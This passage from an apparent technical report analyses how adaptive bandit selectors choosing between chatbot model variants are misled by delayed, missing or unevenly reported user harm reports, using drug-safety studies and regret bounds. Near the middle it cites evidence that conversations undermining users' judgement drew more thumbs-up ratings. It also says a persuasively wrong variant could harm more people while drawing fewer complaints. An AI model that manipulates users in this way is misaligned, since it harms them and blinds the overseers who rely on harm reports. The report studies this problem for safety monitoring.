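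After the visits ended, the ratio of serious to non-serious reactions reported rose for all five drugs. This is plausibly because doctors mention minor side effects when a representative asks, but contact the manufacturer unprompted mainly about serious ones. Matsuda and colleagues think it less likely that the drugs became more dangerous in use, because the sickest patients tend to receive a new drug first, which would have made early reports more serious.

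All the data in this study came from one manufacturer. Every drug had the visits, so we cannot separate the effect of the visits from the effect of the drug being new. Matsuda and colleagues did not know how many patients took each drug. They also did not compare the lag for serious and non-serious reactions, so the study shows that seriousness affects which reactions doctors report, but not whether it affects how quickly they report them.

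The bias described earlier makes a new variant look too safe, but the result points to an opposite bias that makes it look too harmful. If a company with two variants watches the new one more closely, by prompting its users for feedback or reading their complaints first, it will hear about that variant's harms sooner and hear about more minor ones. The two biases could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

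### How many harms go unreported

Lateness can be measured from the reports themselves, but counting unreported harms requires an independent source. Surveys are a rough substitute. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled answers from health professionals about medical devices. About 45% said they had encountered a device-related harmful event, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. If the two groups were comparable, more than 60% of those who had encountered such an event had never reported any.

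These are shares of people, so they do not give the reporting probability. A nurse who saw ten events and reported one would count as someone who reports. The two percentages also come from different sets of studies, and results varied widely between studies. Still, the professionals in these surveys are more likely than most people to recognise that a device has caused harm.

Reporting systems can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation authority's reporting systems. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and employees of the air traffic service supply 7% of the total. The people involved are trained, several of them may notice the same event,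 and a bird strike is usually unmistakable, whereas a chatbot's user is often alone and may never suspect that an answer caused harm.

Harms from chatbots could therefore be less likely to be reported than harms from devices, although chatbot companies have better records of who used what. No published figure establishes whether this is true.

### Surges after launch and publicity

Reports can also come in waves that have little to do with the number of harms. Drug reports typically peak one to two years after launch, a pattern known as the Weber effect. In the Japanese study, reports on three of the five drugs peaked within the first six months, and Matsuda and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the hospital visits. Reports on another drug, eldecalcitol, increased after about 13 to 15 months, mainly because the authorities had lifted a limit on the length of prescriptions and doctors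 were prescribing much more of it. A company could correct for this kind of growth in use by dividing the number of reports by the number of interactions.

Publicity is harder to correct for. The manufacturer of sevelamer, a drug for kidney patients, added intestinal perforation to the warnings on the package insert four months after launch. Matsuda and colleagues suggest that the warning may have prompted additional reports. The painkiller rofecoxib, discussed earlier, is a more extreme case. A news story about a chatbot could lead thousands of users to look back at old conversations and report harms they had not recognised. Those reports would arrive together, regardless of when the conversations took place.

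### Which assumptions the evidence breaks

The theorem on late outcomes requires delays to be independent of the variant, the context, the outcome and each other. A report that never comes has an infinite delay, so a difference in the share of harms reported breaks these assumptions just as a difference in reporting speed does. The theorem allows delays to change over time, so faster reporting after a launch is a problem only because the old and new variants are in use at the same time.

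People report serious harms more readily than mild ones. In the running example, where every harm counts the same, this makes no difference if A and B cause the same mix of harms. If B's harms are milder, its users will report a smaller share of them, and the delay then depends on the variant.

The right-hand column of the table shows what each pattern would mean for model variants. These interpretations are original to this report, and nobody has tested them on AI harm reports.

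| Observed pattern | Assumption it breaks | Possible equivalent for model variants |
|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports studied by Everhart and colleagues | Same delay for all variants | A business partner offers B in its own product and is slow to pass on complaints |
| Reports of side effects arrived sooner during the hospital visits studied by Matsuda and colleagues | Same delay for all variants | Staff follow up complaints about the new variant more actively |
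| Typical lags in the AI Incident Database were about 1 day for deepfakes and 17 days for self-driving cars, on the figures of Abraham and colleagues | Independence from context | Harm from medical advice takes longer to surface than harm from faulty code |
| Coverage rose after Cruise stopped operating, and reports about rofecoxib peaked years after its withdrawal | Independence between reports | One news story prompts many users to report at once |
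| The share of serious reactions rose once the hospital visits had ended | Independence from outcome, or same delay for all variants if harms count equally | Users report a hospital stay but not a headache |
| People who come to no harm have nothing to report | Independence from outcome | The company hears about harms late or never, and about harmless conversations not at all |

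## What if delays differ between variants, users or dates?

Most of these broken assumptions do less damage than they seem to, as long as an outcome's delay is independent of the outcome. To meet that condition, suppose the company sends every user a short survey asking whether the conversation led to harm, and harmed users are as likely to answer as unharmed ones, and as quick. Real surveys would rarely meet this condition, but assuming it separates uneven delay from the harder problem of harm that people report more slowly than its absence, or never report.

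### Averages over the answers that arrive

Suppose a million people use A and 40% of them answer the survey, while a million use B and only 10% answer, perhaps because B runs in a partner's product whose users ignore survey emails. The company receives 400,000 answers about A, 400 of which mention harm, and 100,000 about B, 200 of which do. The rates are therefore 1 harm per 1,000 answers for A and 2 for B, which match the true rates. Having fewer answers makes the estimate for B less precise but not biased. If the company had counted every unanswered survey as harmless, it would have calculated 0.4 per 1,000 for A and 0.2 for B, and chosen B, the more harmful variant.

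Response rates can also differ by context, but then the selector has to average within each context separately. Suppose half the users ask about medicines and half about code. A harms 1.8 per 1,000 users in the medicine group and 0.2 per 1,000 in the code group, and B harms twice as many in each. Among A's users, 40% of the medicine group and 10% of the code group answer. Among B's users, 10% of the medicine group and 40% of the code group answer. The answers within each group give the right rates, but pooling them makes A look worse, at 1.48 per 1,000 compared with 1.04 for B, because A's answers come mostly from the riskier group.

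The selector described earlier already averages within cells of similar context. Users in one cell still differ a little, and some may respond more often than others. But if the true harm rate varies little across a narrow cell, uneven response rates can't shift the cell's average by more than that variation.

### Repairing the proof

In their original proof, Arya and Yang count the outcomes that have arrived in a cell from all variants together, then infer that each variant supplied its share. That inference fails if B's outcomes arrive less often than A's. Counting each variant's outcomes directly fixes this. The fix is derived from their proof and is not a published theorem.

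Take variant i, and let G_i,j(n−j) be the probability that the outcome of interaction j would have arrived by interaction n if the selector had assigned it to i. If this probability depends on the context, use the lowest value over all contexts. Let Q_i,n be the sum of these probabilities over the first n interactions. Whatever has happened before, interaction j falls in a given cell with probability at least p × h_n^d, where p is the lowest value of the context density. It then goes to variant i with probability at least π_n, and its outcome arrives in time with probability at least G_i,j(n−j). The expected number of arrived outcomes from variant i in the cell is therefore at least

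m = p × h_n^d × π_n × Q_i,n

The inequality that Arya and Yang use for counts allows each trial to depend on earlier ones, so it still applies. It bounds the probability that the actual number is below m/2 by exp(−3m/28). The noise in those outcomes averages zero, because arrival is unrelated to the outcome once the variant and the context are fixed. The martingale inequality from the discussion of π_n² then bounds the probability of a large error. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged if

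h_n^d × π_n × Q_i,n / log n → ∞ for every variant i

So the limit still holds, and the variant and context with the fewest answers determine how fast exploration may shrink. With one cell, the response rates above and π_n = n^(−1/4), the condition holds easily. But if the selector favours A throughout, the roughly 42,000 exploratory assignments in the first million interactions yield only about 4,200 answers about B, of which about 8 mention harm.

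The condition fails if some kind of user never answers, such as people who use the chatbot without an account and leave no address. Q_i,n is then zero for that context, and the selector can stay on the wrong variant for those users forever. More exploration would expose more of them without producing any evidence.

Arya and Yang seem to have expected something like this result. They suggest exploring for longer when some arms have large delays, although they assume that delays do not depend on the arm.

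### Published results for a different delay on each arm

Several published theorems allow each arm its own delay distribution, though none of those below also lets the delay depend on context. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) proved one for random rewards with a finite average delay, and found that delay adds a fixed amount to regret instead of multiplying it. One of their methods keeps a separate queue of outcomes for each arm. An ordinary bandit algorithm takes an outcome from an arm's queue each time it chooses that arm, so it never has to deal with a delay.

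Manegueu and colleagues allow the average delay to be infinite. They assume that, for every m and every arm, the chance of an outcome taking more than m rounds is at most m^(−α). Their regret bound has one term that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it would without delay, and another of about (8/gap)^((1−α)/α) that does not grow with the number of rounds. Unlike in the survey, the algorithm cannot distinguish a zero from a missing outcome, and the assumption on delays guarantees that every outcome arrives eventually. This assumption also fits slow reports badly. At a million interactions a week, an exponential delay averaging four weeks satisfies it only if α is below one in a million. The extra term is then astronomically large, so the result supports a conclusion only about the limit of infinitely many rounds.

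Lancewicki and colleagues dropped all restrictions on the delay distributions, provided that delays do not depend on rewards. Their main method is successive elimination, which rotates equally among the arms and drops an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough. For two variants and T interactions, the bound is

regret ≤ (40 log T / gap) × (1/q_A + 1/q_B) + log 2 × gap × (d_A + d_B)

Here d_A is the number of interactions after which a share q_A of A's outcomes have arrived, and similarly for B. The bound holds for every choice of q_A and q_B, and the algorithm doesn't take either as input. Outcomes that never arrive therefore multiply the first term (by 10 if only a tenth arrive), while slow ones add to the second. But the algorithm requires T in advance, so this is a guarantee up to T and not strong consistency. The bound is also loose for rare harms. With response rates of 40%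 and 10%, it exceeds the loss from giving everyone B until about 12 billion interactions.

A phased version handles uneven response rates better. Once a variant has enough outcomes, it is dropped for the rest of the phase while the others continue. Suppose the company wants 100,000 answers about each variant, and 10% of A's users answer and 40% of B's. Equal rotation gives each variant a million users, causing 1,000 extra harms. The phased version gives B only 250,000 users, causing 250. If the response rates are swapped, B needs a million users under either method.

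Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, studied Thompson sampling, an older and more popular method. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each, and uses the arm with the highest draw. They left the method unmodified, updating the distributions whenever outcomes arrived. They proved that its expected regret grows only with log T when each arm has its own delay distribution, even if some outcomes never arrive. Because cumulative regret never falls, this result implies strong consistency, although they do not state this.

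They summarise their bound as having the same order as the one for successive elimination, which treats the gap as a constant. The theorem contains a term in log T / gap² and another in 1/gap³, and 1/gap³ is a billion when the gap is 0.001. The method did much better in their simulations than these terms suggest. It often beat algorithms designed for delay, including when the delays came from a queue and so were not independent.

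### Why always using the favourite can be slow

An example from Lancewicki and colleagues shows why delay can make UCB, the algorithm discussed earlier, lose reward in proportion to the number of arms times the delay. One arm always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 1 or 0 with equal probability. UCB tries each arm once, and about half of the worse arms happen to give 1, which ties them with the best arm. UCB ranks arms by their average plus a bonus that shrinks as outcomes arrive, so it picks one of the tied arms and stays with it until a second outcome arrives, d rounds later. That outcome lowers the arm's bonus, so UCB moves to another tied arm that has only one observed outcome and again stays with it until a second arrives.

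Equal rotation incurs the delay of d rounds only once, so it needs about K × m + d rounds to collect m outcomes from each of K arms, whereas UCB may need K × (m + d). Suppose a company with a million interactions a week tests ten variants and wants 100,000 outcomes from each, and each outcome takes four weeks to arrive. Equal rotation takes about 5 weeks and UCB up to 41. The difference is much smaller with two variants.

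In a simulation with 20 arms and 20,000 rounds, UCB did better than successive elimination when outcomes were prompt, and worse once the delay reached about 200 rounds. Epsilon-greedy selection falls in between. If it gives each of the nine other variants 1% of a million weekly interactions, 40,000 outcomes from each are always pending. It learns more slowly than equal rotation but never has to wait a full delay for new outcomes to start arriving. For Thompson sampling, Wu and Wager's bound on the loss from delay is proportional to the number of arms, and they leave open whether this reflects the method or only their proof.

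### Answers that arrive in bursts

Publicity breaks a different step of the proof, the one showing that the number of answers stays near its expected value. Suppose a news story that would remind users about the survey has a 50% chance of appearing by some date, when the company will have 500,000 answers if the story has appeared and 10,000 if it hasn't. The expected number is 255,000, which is far from both.

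The argument doesn't need the expected number. In their second paper, Arya and Yang first fix the set of interactions whose outcomes have arrived and bound the error of the estimates given that set. They need independent delays only afterwards, to show that the set is large enough. One can instead assume directly that, with probability 1, the actual number of arrived outcomes from each variant in each cell eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. If the timing of the publicity is unrelated to anyone's outcome, the noise still averages zero and the estimates converge. This too is a derivation. Its practical advantage is that a company can count the arrived outcomes in its log but can't observe an expected number.

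Joulani and colleagues use a similar idea for a method that runs many copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy makes one choice and then waits for its outcome, and the method starts a new copy whenever all the others are waiting. Its regret depends on the largest number of outcomes outstanding at any time. They assume independent delays only to estimate that number. If delays were independent and averaged four million interactions, the maximum would stay within half a per cent of four million over the first 100 million interactions. If everyone put off answering until a story appeared in week 10, the maximum would be ten million. The method would be useless here, since four million copies would make only 25 choices each in 100 million interactions.

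Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, go further and let an adversary choose both the contexts and the delays. When the algorithm picks from a finite list of rules for assigning arms, regret is at most the usual term plus a delay term that grows with the square root of the total delay. Bursts then don't prevent consistency, but the guarantee is very weak. With a constant delay of four million interactions, the delay term alone exceeds the regret from giving everyone B until about four trillion interactions. For richer models of the context, their result also requires outcomes to arrive in the order of the interactions, but survey answers would not.

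Neither guarantee is useful if a fixed share of people never answer, because their outcomes stay outstanding for ever and both bounds then grow as fast as the number of interactions.

All this assumes that the story prompts harmed and unharmed users equally, but a story about people harmed by a chatbot would surely prompt harmed users more.

### When harm rates or users change

The theorem assumes that each variant's harm rate in a given context never changes. If the rate changes, an adaptive selector can choose the wrong variant even when every outcome arrives without delay. Suppose a wave of flu triples both variants' harm rates in the second week because more people ask about medicines, and the selector happens to favour B in the first week and A in the second.

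| | Users of A | Harms from A | Users of B | Harms from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 900,000 | 1,800 |
| Week 2 | 900,000 | 2,700 | 100,000 | 600 |
| Both weeks | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |

B is twice as harmful as A in each week, yet its overall harm rate is lower, at 2.4 per 1,000 against 2.8, because the selector gave A most of the users in the dangerous week. A trial with a fixed split would have avoided this error because each variant's share of users would have been the same in both weeks.

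Because assignment was random, the company can correct the error if it logged the probabilities. Dividing each variant's weekly harm count by the probability that the selector assigned that variant that week turns A's 100 and 2,700 harms into 1,000 and 3,000, and B's into 2,000 and 6,000. Over two million users, that is 2 harms per 1,000 for A and 4 for B, which ranks them correctly. If the selector had given A no users in the first week, this correction would not work, because there would be no data on A from that week to reweight.

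If the only change is that more people ask about medicines, and the context records the subject, analysing each cell separately accounts for it. Including the date in the context is harder, because the theorem requires every context to keep recurring, and a past week never recurs. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptivity and Confounding in Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, offer a way round this. In one of their examples, rewards depend on the day of the week, so an algorithm that reacts quickly may use Tuesday's results to discard an arm that would have been best over the whole week.

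Their method modifies Thompson sampling. It draws each arm with the probability that it is best on average over all the days, repeats this until two different arms have come up, then picks one of the two at random. The bound they prove does not depend on the order of the days or other contexts, and it allows outcomes to be delayed until the experiment ends. But it applies only to the quality of the final decision and does not cover what happens to users during the experiment. It also protects only against influences the company has included in its model.

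Comparing old reports cannot help if the ranking changes too quickly. Suppose the safer variant alternated between A and B every four weeks and every report took exactly four weeks to arrive. A selector that followed the latest reports would choose the more harmful variant every time. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, conclude that learning is impossible when conditions change about as fast as outcomes arrive, unless an earlier signal is available.

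The signal must have a stable link to the final outcome. Suppose an automatic check flags wrong answers about medicines, and one flagged answer in 50 leads to harm. If an update to a variant raises the share of its answers that are flagged from 5% to 10%, the company can infer the same day that the harm rate has risen from 1 to 2 per 1,000. *Delayed Bandits* (2023), which analyses this kind of problem, lets the link between arm (here, the variant) and signal change arbitrarily but requires the loss that follows a given signal to keep the same distribution. Its analysis would therefore cover a sudden change in the model but not a change in how users act on flagged answers, for instance if they began to check them with a pharmacist.

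### Reports that do not name the variant

So far the company has known which variant produced each answer. Suppose instead that reports identify only the product, and that A and B each get half the traffic every day. The company then receives a single stream of reports that would look the same whichever variant was more harmful, so no amount of data would show which one is.

*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) shows how an algorithm can still learn from such a stream when it sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. The algorithm uses one arm for a long, unbroken block, then the next, so that most of the rewards arriving during a block belong to that block's arm. After each set of blocks, it eliminates the arms that have done clearly worse and compares the remaining ones more finely. Some versions add a "bridge"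 after each set, during which the algorithm keeps using a remaining arm but ignores the rewards that arrive.

At the edges of a block, some of its rewards arrive too late and some of the previous arm's rewards arrive instead. The resulting error in the block's total is about the average delay times the difference between the two arms' means. Relative to the gap, the error in the block's average is therefore

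average delay / length of block

Longer blocks can make it as small as needed. Pike-Burke and colleagues prove that regret is then nearly as low as when the algorithm can tell which arm produced each reward, if it knows the average delay or an upper limit on that average. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) lists a later method that needs neither, but its regret bound grows as T^(2/3).

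Harm reports are too slow for this approach. With an average delay of four weeks, reducing the error to a tenth of the gap takes a 40-week block. In the running example, with a million interactions a week, giving everyone B for that long would cause 40,000 extra harms. The company would also have tried the two variants at different times of year, so any seasonal change in harm would look like a difference between them. Scheduling alone can't solve the problem for a company that has both anonymous reports and changing conditions, because it would need long blocks for the first and both variants running side by side for the second.

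Making reports identifiable is much more efficient. *Stochastic Submodular Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Bandit Feedback* (2023) points out that an algorithm need not repeat arms in this way if it eventually learns the reward of each action. A chatbot company can do this by tracing reports through its logs. If it can trace only some of them, it can discard the rest, provided that the chance of tracing a report doesn't depend on the variant or the outcome.

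### Harm built up over several conversations

Some harms can't be traced to a single conversation. For example, a user may come to rely on a chatbot emotionally over three months of daily use. *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019) models this structure, with the reward of one action spread over several later rounds and mixed with the rewards of other actions. If the selector assigns each conversation separately, the user's history contains both variants, and we can't tell which caused the harm even with a perfect log.

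Comparing users by how much of each variant they received would help only a little. Suppose each user has 30 conversations, and the selector assigns A or B to each conversation with equal probability. About 96% of users would get B in 10 to 20 of their conversations. Exposure would differ so little between users that it would be hard to estimate the difference in harm between the variants.

The company can avoid this by assigning each user to one variant for all their conversations. A report then needs to identify only the user. The theorem still applies if one user counts as one interaction, with a reward of 1 if the user comes to no harm during a fixed period. The selector would shift traffic by changing how it assigns new users. Existing users would keep their variant, because moving someone from B to A would mix the histories again.

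This makes learning slower. A sample of thirty million conversations becomes a sample of a million users, and the outcome of a three-month period is unknown for at least three months. The risk also falls more unevenly, because the people assigned to B get it every time. Each variant also has to stay the same for the whole three months. If a company changed its models as often as OpenAI changed its Instant models in early 2026, a user would meet about four versions in that time, even if the company never moved anyone between variants.

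## What if harmful outcomes are reported more slowly than harmless ones, or never?

If harmed users report less readily than unharmed ones, the reports can give the wrong harm rates no matter how many arrive, and an adaptive selector can permanently settle on the wrong variant. The earlier survey example avoided this problem by assuming that harmed users answered as often and as quickly as unharmed ones. Suppose instead that only 10% of the people B harmed answer, perhaps because many of the others are too ill, while 40% of all other users do. A million users of B would then return 200 answers that mention harm and about 399,000 that don't, or 0.5 harms per 1,000 answers. A's answers would still show 1 per 1,000, so B would look half as harmful as A when it is twice as harmful.

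When harm is rare, the rate among the answers is approximately

observed harm rate = true harm rate × (share of harmed users who answer / share of unharmed users who answer)

The factor in brackets is 1 for A and 1/4 for B. Sending the survey to a hundred million people would make the measurement more precise, but it would still measure the wrong rate.

### Slow answers and missing answers

Late reports of harm do less lasting damage than missing ones. If unharmed users answer the same day and harmed users take four weeks on average, but both groups are equally likely to answer eventually, a new variant looks safer than it is until the late answers arrive.

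The selector can use those late answers only if it can go back to a variant it had rejected. Lancewicki and colleagues ran a test with three arms and 60,000 rounds, in which the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late, while all other outcomes arrived immediately. Standard successive elimination, which works well under delays unrelated to outcomes, dropped the best arm and never brought it back, even though the missing outcomes were only delayed. UCB never drops an arm for good, but it favoured the worse arms early on and lost more than a method designed for such delays.

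Some loss is unavoidable even with the best method. In their proof, Lancewicki and colleagues compare two situations that look identical until the late outcomes arrive. If the gap between the arms' success rates is 0.1, arm 1 succeeds half the time in both situations, while arm 2 succeeds 40% of the time in one and 60% in the other. A fifth of arm 2's outcomes are late. These are all failures in the first situation and all successes in the second, so half of the prompt outcomes are successes in both. No algorithm can tell whether arm 2 is better or worse than arm 1 until the delay ends, or ever if the late outcomes never arrive. In at least one of the two situations, any algorithm will therefore use the worse arm for at least half of the delay, so its regret will be at least half the gap times the delay.

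### When users report only harms

Without a survey, a company hears only from people who complain, so the average of the outcomes that arrive is 0 for every variant.

The starting rule also fails, because Arya and Yang's selector doesn't begin to choose until it has an outcome from every variant. Here, that means each variant must have harmed someone who then reports it. With 0.3 reported harms per 1,000 interactions for one variant and 0.2 for the other, this takes about 12,700 interactions on average, plus the reporting delay. For a kind of death that users of each variant report once in ten million interactions, it takes about 30 million. If one variant never caused harm, the starting phase would never end. If the phase does end, the averages are tied at 0 and no later report can separate them, so the choice depends on how the company programmed the selector to break ties.

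Counting every interaction without a report as harmless can favour the more harmful variant if some harms are never reported. In the earlier example, the error from doing this shrank with time only because every harmed user eventually reported. Suppose instead that users ever report only 30% of A's harms and 10% of B's. The observed rates then approach 0.3 per 1,000 for A and 0.2 for B, although the true rates are 1 and 2. After a million interactions with each variant, all old enough for any report to have arrived, the company would have about 300 reports about A and 200 about B. Chance would account for a difference of only about 22 either way, so the reports would look like strong evidence for B. A randomised selector with a shrinking exploration probability would eventually send nearly all users to B, causing about 1,000 more harms per million interactions than A would.

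Under-reporting causes this error only because users report harms from the two variants at different rates. If they reported 10% of the harms from both, the observed rates would be 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and the selector would settle on A. Since B is twice as harmful, the observed rates rank the variants correctly as long as harms from B are more than half as likely to be reported as harms from A.

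Random assignment does not ensure that users of A and B are equally likely to report harm, because the variant itself may affect reporting. A variant that gives wrong answers more persuasively could harm more people and draw fewer complaints. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this from thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could undermine users' own judgement or control over their actions, had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations. This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and a thumbs-up is not the same as a decision not to report harm. Still, it suggests that a company should not assume that users report harm from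 both variants at the same rate.

### Two worlds with the same reports

A better algorithm cannot solve this problem, because the same reports could come from a world in which B really is safer.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's true harms per 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of A's harms that users report | 30% | 30% |
| A's reported harms per 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B's true harms per 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
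| Share of B's harms that users report | 10% | 100% |
| B's reported harms per 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safer variant | A | B |

Suppose the reports also take equally long to arrive in both worlds. Every sequence of assignments and reports then has the same probability in World 1 as in World 2, so any selector sends the same average share of users to B in both. To be strongly consistent, a selector would have to send B a share that tends to 0 in World 1 and to 1 in World 2, which is impossible however much it explores.

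The same numbers give the size of the unavoidable loss. A selector that sends a share q of users to B causes 1,000 × q extra harms per million interactions in World 1 and 800 × (1 − q) in World 2. The larger of these figures is smallest when q is 4/9, where both are about 444. Every selector therefore causes at least 444 extra harms per million interactions in at least one of the worlds, and no selector has a better worst case than one that ignores all reports and assigns 4/9 of users to B at random.

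In an extreme example from Manegueu and colleagues' model of online purchases, one arm always earns a reward that never arrives and another never earns anything, so both produce the same data. Their limit on long delays, described earlier, excludes such cases. The algorithm must take this limit as an input because, under their main assumption, the limit cannot be estimated from the data. A company could likewise assume that users eventually report every harm, but its reports could not confirm this.

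### Allowing for the worst and the best

A cautious company could calculate how bad and how good each variant might be, given the outcomes that haven't been reported. Lancewicki and colleagues' method, optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination, does this. For each variant, it calculates a lower bound by counting every missing outcome as 0 (the worst) and an upper bound by counting every missing outcome as 1 (the best), then widens the range between them to allow for chance. It uses the remaining variants equally and drops one only when its upper bound falls below another's lower bound.

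Apart from chance, the distance between an arm's two bounds is its share of missing outcomes. To separate two variants whose means differ by 0.001, the algorithm therefore needs almost every outcome. For two variants, the proven bound is

regret ≤ 1,166 × log T / gap + 4 × log 2 × (d_A + d_B)

where T is the number of interactions and d_A is the number of interactions after which a share 1 − gap/4 of A's outcomes have arrived, with d_B defined in the same way. For a gap of 0.001, that share is 99.975%. If every outcome, harmful or harmless, took an exponentially distributed time averaging four weeks, the wait would be about 33 weeks. At a million interactions a week, the delay term alone would be about 184 million, which exceeds the loss from giving everyone B until about 184 billion interactions. Lancewicki and colleagues conjecture that the delay term should also contain the gap as a factor,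 which would reduce it to about 184,000.

Harm reports are far worse than this example, because the company never hears about the harmless interactions, which make up at least 99.8% of the total. The share of known outcomes never reaches 99.975%, so the bound is infinite. Every variant's lower bound also stays below zero, because no report adds a success. The algorithm therefore never drops a variant and keeps splitting traffic evenly, which causes 500 extra harms per million interactions.

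In simulations, Han (2026), *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, found that the method did no better than an even split in all 32 test problems where the best arm produced no reports or only reports of failures. Ordinary successive elimination and its phased version did worse. In 24 problems where the best arm produced only reports of failures and the other arms also produced reports of successes, both methods dropped the best arm in all 768 runs. A company could create the same situation by surveying all of B's users while waiting for complaints about A.

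### Counting only the missing harm

Han's own method, Balanced Historical Optimism, uses only the upper bound. It counts every missing outcome as the best possible reward, 1, which for harm reports means treating a missing report as harmless. It then adds a margin for chance and keeps the lowest value each arm's bound has reached so far. Among the arms whose bounds are close to the highest, it always picks the one it has used least, and it never drops an arm permanently.

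Counting unreported outcomes as harmless caused the earlier error, but it can only make a variant look too safe. Except by chance, A's bound therefore never falls below A's true mean reward, so A always remains a candidate. The selector stops choosing B once it has enough reports of B's harm to bring B's bound below A's, even if it has no reports about A.

Han measures what is still missing with

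b(h) = the share of a variant's interactions that caused a harm still unreported h interactions later

The weighted cutoff, w, is the smallest h at which b(h) is no more than c × gap, where c is at least 0 and less than 1. Harmless interactions add nothing to b(h), so it does not matter if users never report them. Suppose that users eventually report all of B's harms, after an average of four weeks, and that c = 1/2. The cutoff is then about 5.5 weeks, when unreported harm has fallen to 0.5 per 1,000 interactions, a quarter of B's harms. The previous method needed 33 weeks, even with users reporting harmless interactions too.

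For two variants, Han proves that

regret ≤ 18,473 × log(2eT) / ((1 − c)² × gap) + 9,264 × w × log²(ew) / (1 − c)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The algorithm needs to know T but not c, w or the gap. If the cutoff is finite, regret per interaction tends to zero as T grows. This is slightly weaker than strong consistency, because the result concerns average regret and the algorithm has to know in advance how many interactions there will be.

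The constants make the bound useless as a forecast. Even if users reported every harm immediately, the bound would exceed the loss from giving everyone B until there had been about 530 billion interactions. It is useful for showing which kind of missing information matters.

It also shows that a selector can find the safer variant even when nobody can work out how safe that variant is. In one of Han's examples, the best arm's outcomes are never reported, and its success rate could be either 75% or 100%. No amount of data could show which rate is right. The other arm's outcomes are always reported, and the method still has low regret because those reports show that this arm succeeds only half the time. In the same way, reports about B could be enough to move users to A even if nobody knew A's harm rate.

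### How much of B's harm must users report?

The condition becomes simple once it is written in harm rates. The cutoff is finite for some c below 1 if the harm from B that users never report is smaller than the gap. B's unreported harm is its true rate minus its reported rate, and the gap is B's true rate minus A's true rate. Hence

the selector settles on A if B's reported harm rate > A's true harm rate

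This form of the condition is derived from Han's theorem. It holds whatever share of A's harms users report, because A's reported rate cannot exceed its true rate. Reports of unrelated illnesses raise both observed rates about equally.

If users report 60% of B's harms, B's reported rate is 1.2 per 1,000, above A's true rate of 1.0, and the condition holds. If they report 10%, B's reported rate is 0.2 and the condition fails. The method can still choose correctly when the condition fails, because Han also proves that it is consistent whenever the arm that looks best with all permanently missing outcomes counted as successes is the best arm. For model variants, this means the variant with the lower reported harm rate must be the safer one. If the worse variant has the lower reported rate, the method sends nearly all users to it.

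| Share of B's harms that users report | B's reported harms per 1,000 | Where the selector settles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | A |
| 60% | 1.2 | A |
| 50% | 1.0 | A, unless users report all of A's harms, which makes the variants look equal |
| 30% | 0.6 | A if users report less than 60% of A's harms, B if they report more |
| 10% | 0.2 | A if users report less than 20% of A's harms, B if they report more |

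In the last two rows, the selector makes the right choice only because A's harms are poorly reported. If users became better at reporting A's harms while reporting about B stayed the same, the selector could switch to the more harmful variant.

The table also applies to the epsilon-greedy selector if it counts silence as harmless and never stops exploring. If the distribution of delays, measured in interactions, stays the same, the share of recent interactions in each variant's record shrinks towards zero, so the variant's observed rate tends to its reported rate. This too is a derivation, not a published theorem. Traffic that keeps growing breaks the assumption about delays. If traffic grows by 28% a week and the average delay is four weeks, only half of the harms that users will eventually report have been reported at any time. A reporting probability of 60% would then be effectively 30%,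 and B's observed rate would be 0.6 per 1,000.

The closer the variants' harm rates are, the more reporting is needed. The probability that a harm from B is reported has to exceed A's harm rate divided by B's. If B were ten times as harmful as A, users would have to report more than 10% of its harms, but if B were only 10% more harmful, they would have to report more than 91%. In the earlier invented example, where about 13% of harms were counted, B would have to be more than 7.5 times as harmful as A for the condition to guarantee the right choice. Harm reports can therefore identify a far more harmful variant even when most harms go unreported, but they are unreliable for detecting a moderate difference.

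If the selector chooses separately in each context, the condition must also hold in each one. Suppose again that A harms 1.8 per 1,000 users who ask about medicines and 0.2 per 1,000 who ask about code. B harms twice as many in both groups, and the groups are the same size. If users report 60% of B's medical harms and 20% of its coding harms, B's overall reported rate is 1.12 per 1,000, which is above A's true rate of 1.0. But B's reported rate among users who ask about code is only 0.08 per 1,000, so the selector settles on B for those users if they report more than 40% of A's harms.

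The condition is hard to apply in practice mainly because it compares B's reported rate with A's true rate, which the company can't observe. The company needs an upper limit on A's true rate from another source, such as an audit of a random sample of users.

### What happens close to the boundary

Even when the condition holds, a narrow margin makes learning slow. If users report 60% of B's harms, unreported harm is 0.8 per 1,000, or 80% of the gap, so c has to be at least 0.8 and the factor 1/(1 − c)² in the first term of Han's bound is at least 25. The factor is this large because the company has to allow for users reporting all of A's harms, in which case the visible difference is only 0.2 per 1,000, a fifth of the true gap. Han constructs a family of problems in which this inverse-square factor applies to every algorithm, so it is not due to a weakness of one method. If users in fact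 report only 30% of A's harms, the visible difference is 0.9 per 1,000 and learning is much faster.

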